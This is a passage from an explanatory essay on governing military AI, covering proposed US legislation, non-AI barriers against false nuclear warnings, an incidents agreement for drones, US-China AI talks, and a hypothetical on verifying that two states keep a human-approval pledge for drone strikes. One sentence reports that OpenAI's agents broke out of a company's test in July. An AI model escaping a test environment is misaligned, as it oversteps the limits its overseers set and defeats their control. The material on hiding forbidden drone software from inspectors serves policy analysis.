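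After June, each chamber still had to pass its version of the bill, both had to agree on a compromise, and the president had to sign it. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust guardrails. As of early December, it is unclear whether the Senate committee's provisions have survived, so they are best treated as a proposal.

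Even if the bill's provisions pass unchanged, they would make a flexible phrase permanent without saying how much judgment is appropriate. The requirements for supervision and records are firmer, but someone has to check compliance. The bill gives part of that job to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The nuclear clause covers the decision to launch but not the choice of targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to cover in a separate bill. An AI system could also still produce the warning that leads a president to make that decision.

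### Barriers in nuclear command

A promise to keep humans in control does not prevent false warnings from reaching them. The European Leadership Network and its partners want to close this gap with the project *Firebreaks*. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, has likewise proposed automated barriers against escalation that AI makes possible. The following example shows one way such a barrier could work.

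An AI system combines data from satellites and radars and reports incoming missiles. Before the report can raise the alert level, it has to pass through a small, separate device that contains no AI. The device checks whether two different kinds of sensor, reporting over separate lines, have detected the missiles. If only one has, the device holds back the alert and shows officers the raw data from both kinds of sensor. Officers can override the device, so it can't permanently block a real attack warning, but they have to do so deliberately and give a reason.

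On 9 November 1979, a similar check worked without a device. Data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the American air-defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Because the satellite and radar sites were separate from the faulty computer, officers could contact them directly. None of the sites had detected a missile, and the officers dismissed the warning within minutes.

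AI could remove that separation while seeming to preserve it. Suppose that each of two sensors raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will raise one on the same day about once in a million days. Now suppose the same AI model interprets the data from both sensors and causes a tenth of each one's false alarms, always on the same days. Both will then raise false alarms together about once in 10,000 days, roughly 100 times as often. Officers would still see two confirmations and might trust them as much as before.

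Another kind of barrier would slow automated systems down. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes as trading programs reacted to each other. A futures exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices steadied and then recovered. A military version might hold back automated replies for a few minutes if two forces began exchanging fire much faster than expected, so commanders could assess the situation.

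But the exchange could stop buyers and sellers at the same moment, and no one can do that to two opposing armies. If only one side pauses, it may lose aircraft or ships. Its officers would then bypass the barrier or set its limit so high that it never triggers. An enemy who learned the limit could also deliberately trigger a pause just before attacking. A pause is easier to accept for forces that can safely wait, such as missiles on submarines, than for a base with drones approaching it.

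Unlike a treaty, a checking device doesn't depend on trust or inspections, because a government gains from preventing its own accidental war even if its rival does nothing. Nuclear-armed states would therefore probably prefer such devices to outside rules such as the UN resolution on nuclear command, which none of them supported. The more likely obstacles are commanders who fear delay and the secrecy of these systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a device exists or works.

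A secret barrier cannot reassure a rival. Two governments could describe the rule to each other, such as the need for two kinds of sensor, without revealing where the sensors are or how to deceive them. This would not prove that the rule was being followed, but a rival told that a false alarm must pass a second check would have slightly less reason to fear one.

### Rules for accidents between rivals

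In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly followed, crowded and sometimes hit each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships watching the other side's vessels to keep a safe distance, and it banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at them. Both navies also had to use agreed signals, pass complaints through naval attachés and meet every year to go over what had gone wrong.

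The agreement asked the navies to give up very little. It did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail, and it set no minimum distance in metres. In terms of the repeated game, a captain had little to gain from crossing the line, since a collision could sink his own ship, and the other ship's crew could see a violation at once. The agreement did not end deliberate provocation, and in February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

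Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. A version for drones and uncrewed vessels might require them to keep clear of the other side's crewed ships, show a signal when operating autonomously and break off when they receive an agreed warning. If one broke these rules, its owner would tell the other side within an hour. Such notice matters more for uncrewed systems than for crewed ships, because they have no crew on board to explain the incident by radio.

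A drone's owner could truthfully blame the software after an accident, but could also make the same claim to hide a deliberate attack. Suppose that a drone model attacks by mistake on one flight in 10,000, and that five of these drones hit the same radar station in a week of 500 flights. If mistakes were independent, the chance of five or more in that week would be far below one in a million. But all five drones run the same software, and a single error could make each of them mistake the radar for a legitimate target, so the strikes may still be accidental. An incidents agreement for AI would need a rule for this case, such as grounding the model until the owner explains the failure. An attacker would then at least lose the use of its drones for a while.

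The United States and China have begun a less specific effort. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios and Reuters reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

It is unclear whether the arrangement covers military use. An "AI incident" could mean a drone firing at a ship or an agent breaking out of a company's test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The two cases involve different officials, and a channel between people who supervise AI companies would be of little use to an admiral. The leaders' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is still the two countries' clearest agreement on military AI.

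A channel also fails if one side won't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The naval agreement of 1972 was less vulnerable to this because officers met every year, crisis or not, and had routine business to discuss. The dialogue could become more like this if both armed forces sent people to it. It is politically easy to hold, which explains why a president who opposes regulating AI at home could support it, but talks that require so little of either government may not change anything.

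### Two states and one pledge

All of these proposals depend on what one state can find out about another. Suppose two neighbours, Arland and Borland, each have 1,000 attack drones and pledge that a person will approve every strike. Borland secretly sets 50 of its drones to search for their own targets if they lose their radio link before an operator has chosen one for them. Arland wants to know whether Borland is keeping the pledge.

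| Evidence | What Arland could learn | What Borland could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What Borland's rules require | Everything its forces do in practice |
| Physical features | Whether a drone can recognise targets, and whether it has a lock that only an outside signal opens | Whether a person or a computer sends the signal |
| Test records | How one version behaves when its link fails | Other versions, and tests that went badly |
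| Decision logs | Who approved each recorded strike, and how quickly | Strikes it never recorded, and false approvals |
| Inspections | Which software the drones carry that day | Which software they carry the next day |

Physical features are the easiest evidence to check, and American and Russian inspectors relied on them for years to count warheads on missiles. Inspectors can learn less from the physical features of a drone. If Borland's drones had no camera or computer capable of recognising a tank, they could not choose one. But a drone that only follows the tank its operator selected needs the same parts. Borland therefore has a good reason to fit them to every drone, and Arland can't conclude much from finding them.

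A lock on each warhead would let inspectors verify more. Borland could fit each warhead with a small chip that arms it only after receiving a fresh code, and that the drone's main software can't rewrite. The operator would send the code when selecting a target, while the link still worked, so the drone could finish the attack even if the link was then jammed. An inspector who examined the chip would know that no drone fitted with it could attack without a message from outside, but not whether an officer had studied the target or a server was sending codes to every drone that requested one.

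Decision logs come closest to showing human control itself. A useful entry would record when the software proposed a target, what the officer saw, and when the officer approved or rejected it. If Borland's officers approved 2,000 targets in a row after four seconds each, the log would show it, even though every strike had formal approval. The army could also plant wrong targets among the real ones as a test, and inspectors could check the log to see whether officers rejected them.

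Borland could rewrite its logs before showing them. To prevent this, it could send Arland a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the whole file. Arland can't read the log from the fingerprint, but if Borland later changes a single entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint.

Arland knows about many of the strikes because they hit its territory. After the war, it could pick 40 of them at random and ask a neutral inspector to find their entries in Borland's log. If one strike in ten had no approval, the chance that at least one of the 40 would be missing from the log is about 98 percent. Borland could defeat this check only by having its software write a false approval during the attack. The inspector would then compare the names in the log with duty rosters, and might find approvals under the name of an officer who was on leave at the time.

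This arrangement is demanding and works mostly in hindsight. Borland would be unlikely to open its logs during a war, because they would also reveal how it finds its targets. It is more realistic to use them as evidence in a later inquiry, or to show an ally how its partner fights. Even then, the logs exist only if a law or treaty has required the army to keep them.

Arland can gather some evidence about whether Borland's operators select each target, and it doesn't need Borland's permission. Its jammers could cut the radio link between Borland's drones and their operators in an area before any of Arland's tanks arrive there. If a drone then attacks one of those tanks, no operator could have selected that tank by radio. Arland could also recover the drone's wreck and examine its memory. One such attack might still be a malfunction, or the operator might have approved every tank in the area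 in advance. But Arland can collect evidence from many attacks, and Borland can't choose which wrecks Arland finds.

### How an update could undo it

Now suppose that Borland accepts inspections. Inspectors choose 30 of its 1,000 drones at random and read the software on each. If 50 drones have the forbidden setting, the inspectors have about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one. That would be enough to deter a crossing in most cases of the repeated game.

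The calculation assumes that the 50 drones still have the setting when the inspectors arrive. The permitted and forbidden versions may differ by only one line, the one that sets whether a drone returns or searches after losing its link. If it takes ten minutes to change a drone, 20 technicians can change all 50 in 25 minutes. Inspectors who gave an hour's notice would find nothing, and Borland could restore the setting while they drove back to the airport. The chance of detection would fall from 79 percent to almost zero, leaving Borland with almost no reason for restraint.

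Inspectors could leave a device on each drone that records the fingerprint of its software, so that any later change would show. But armies change their drones' software all the time, often to get past the enemy's latest jammers, and permitted updates would change the fingerprint too. Someone would have to read the code to tell which updates are forbidden. Borland won't let Arland do that, because Arland could also use the code to learn how to jam the drones. A neutral laboratory might read it instead, but if the drones recognise targets by machine learning, retraining can change their behaviour even when an expert sees nothing suspicious in the code.

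It is easier to keep the approval step separate from everything that has to change. Borland could update its navigation and target recognition as often as it liked, while the chip that arms the warhead stayed the same. Inspectors would examine and seal only the chip, so they would have much less to check and Borland would have fewer secrets to protect.

Borland could still decide to abandon the pledge on the first day of a war, but these measures would slow it down. If the restriction were only in software, Borland could send the forbidden setting to all 1,000 drones by radio in minutes, and Arland would learn of it when they attacked. If technicians had to open every drone and replace a sealed chip, at an hour per drone, 20 technicians would need 50 hours. Arland's intelligence services might notice the work, which would give the two governments about two days to talk.
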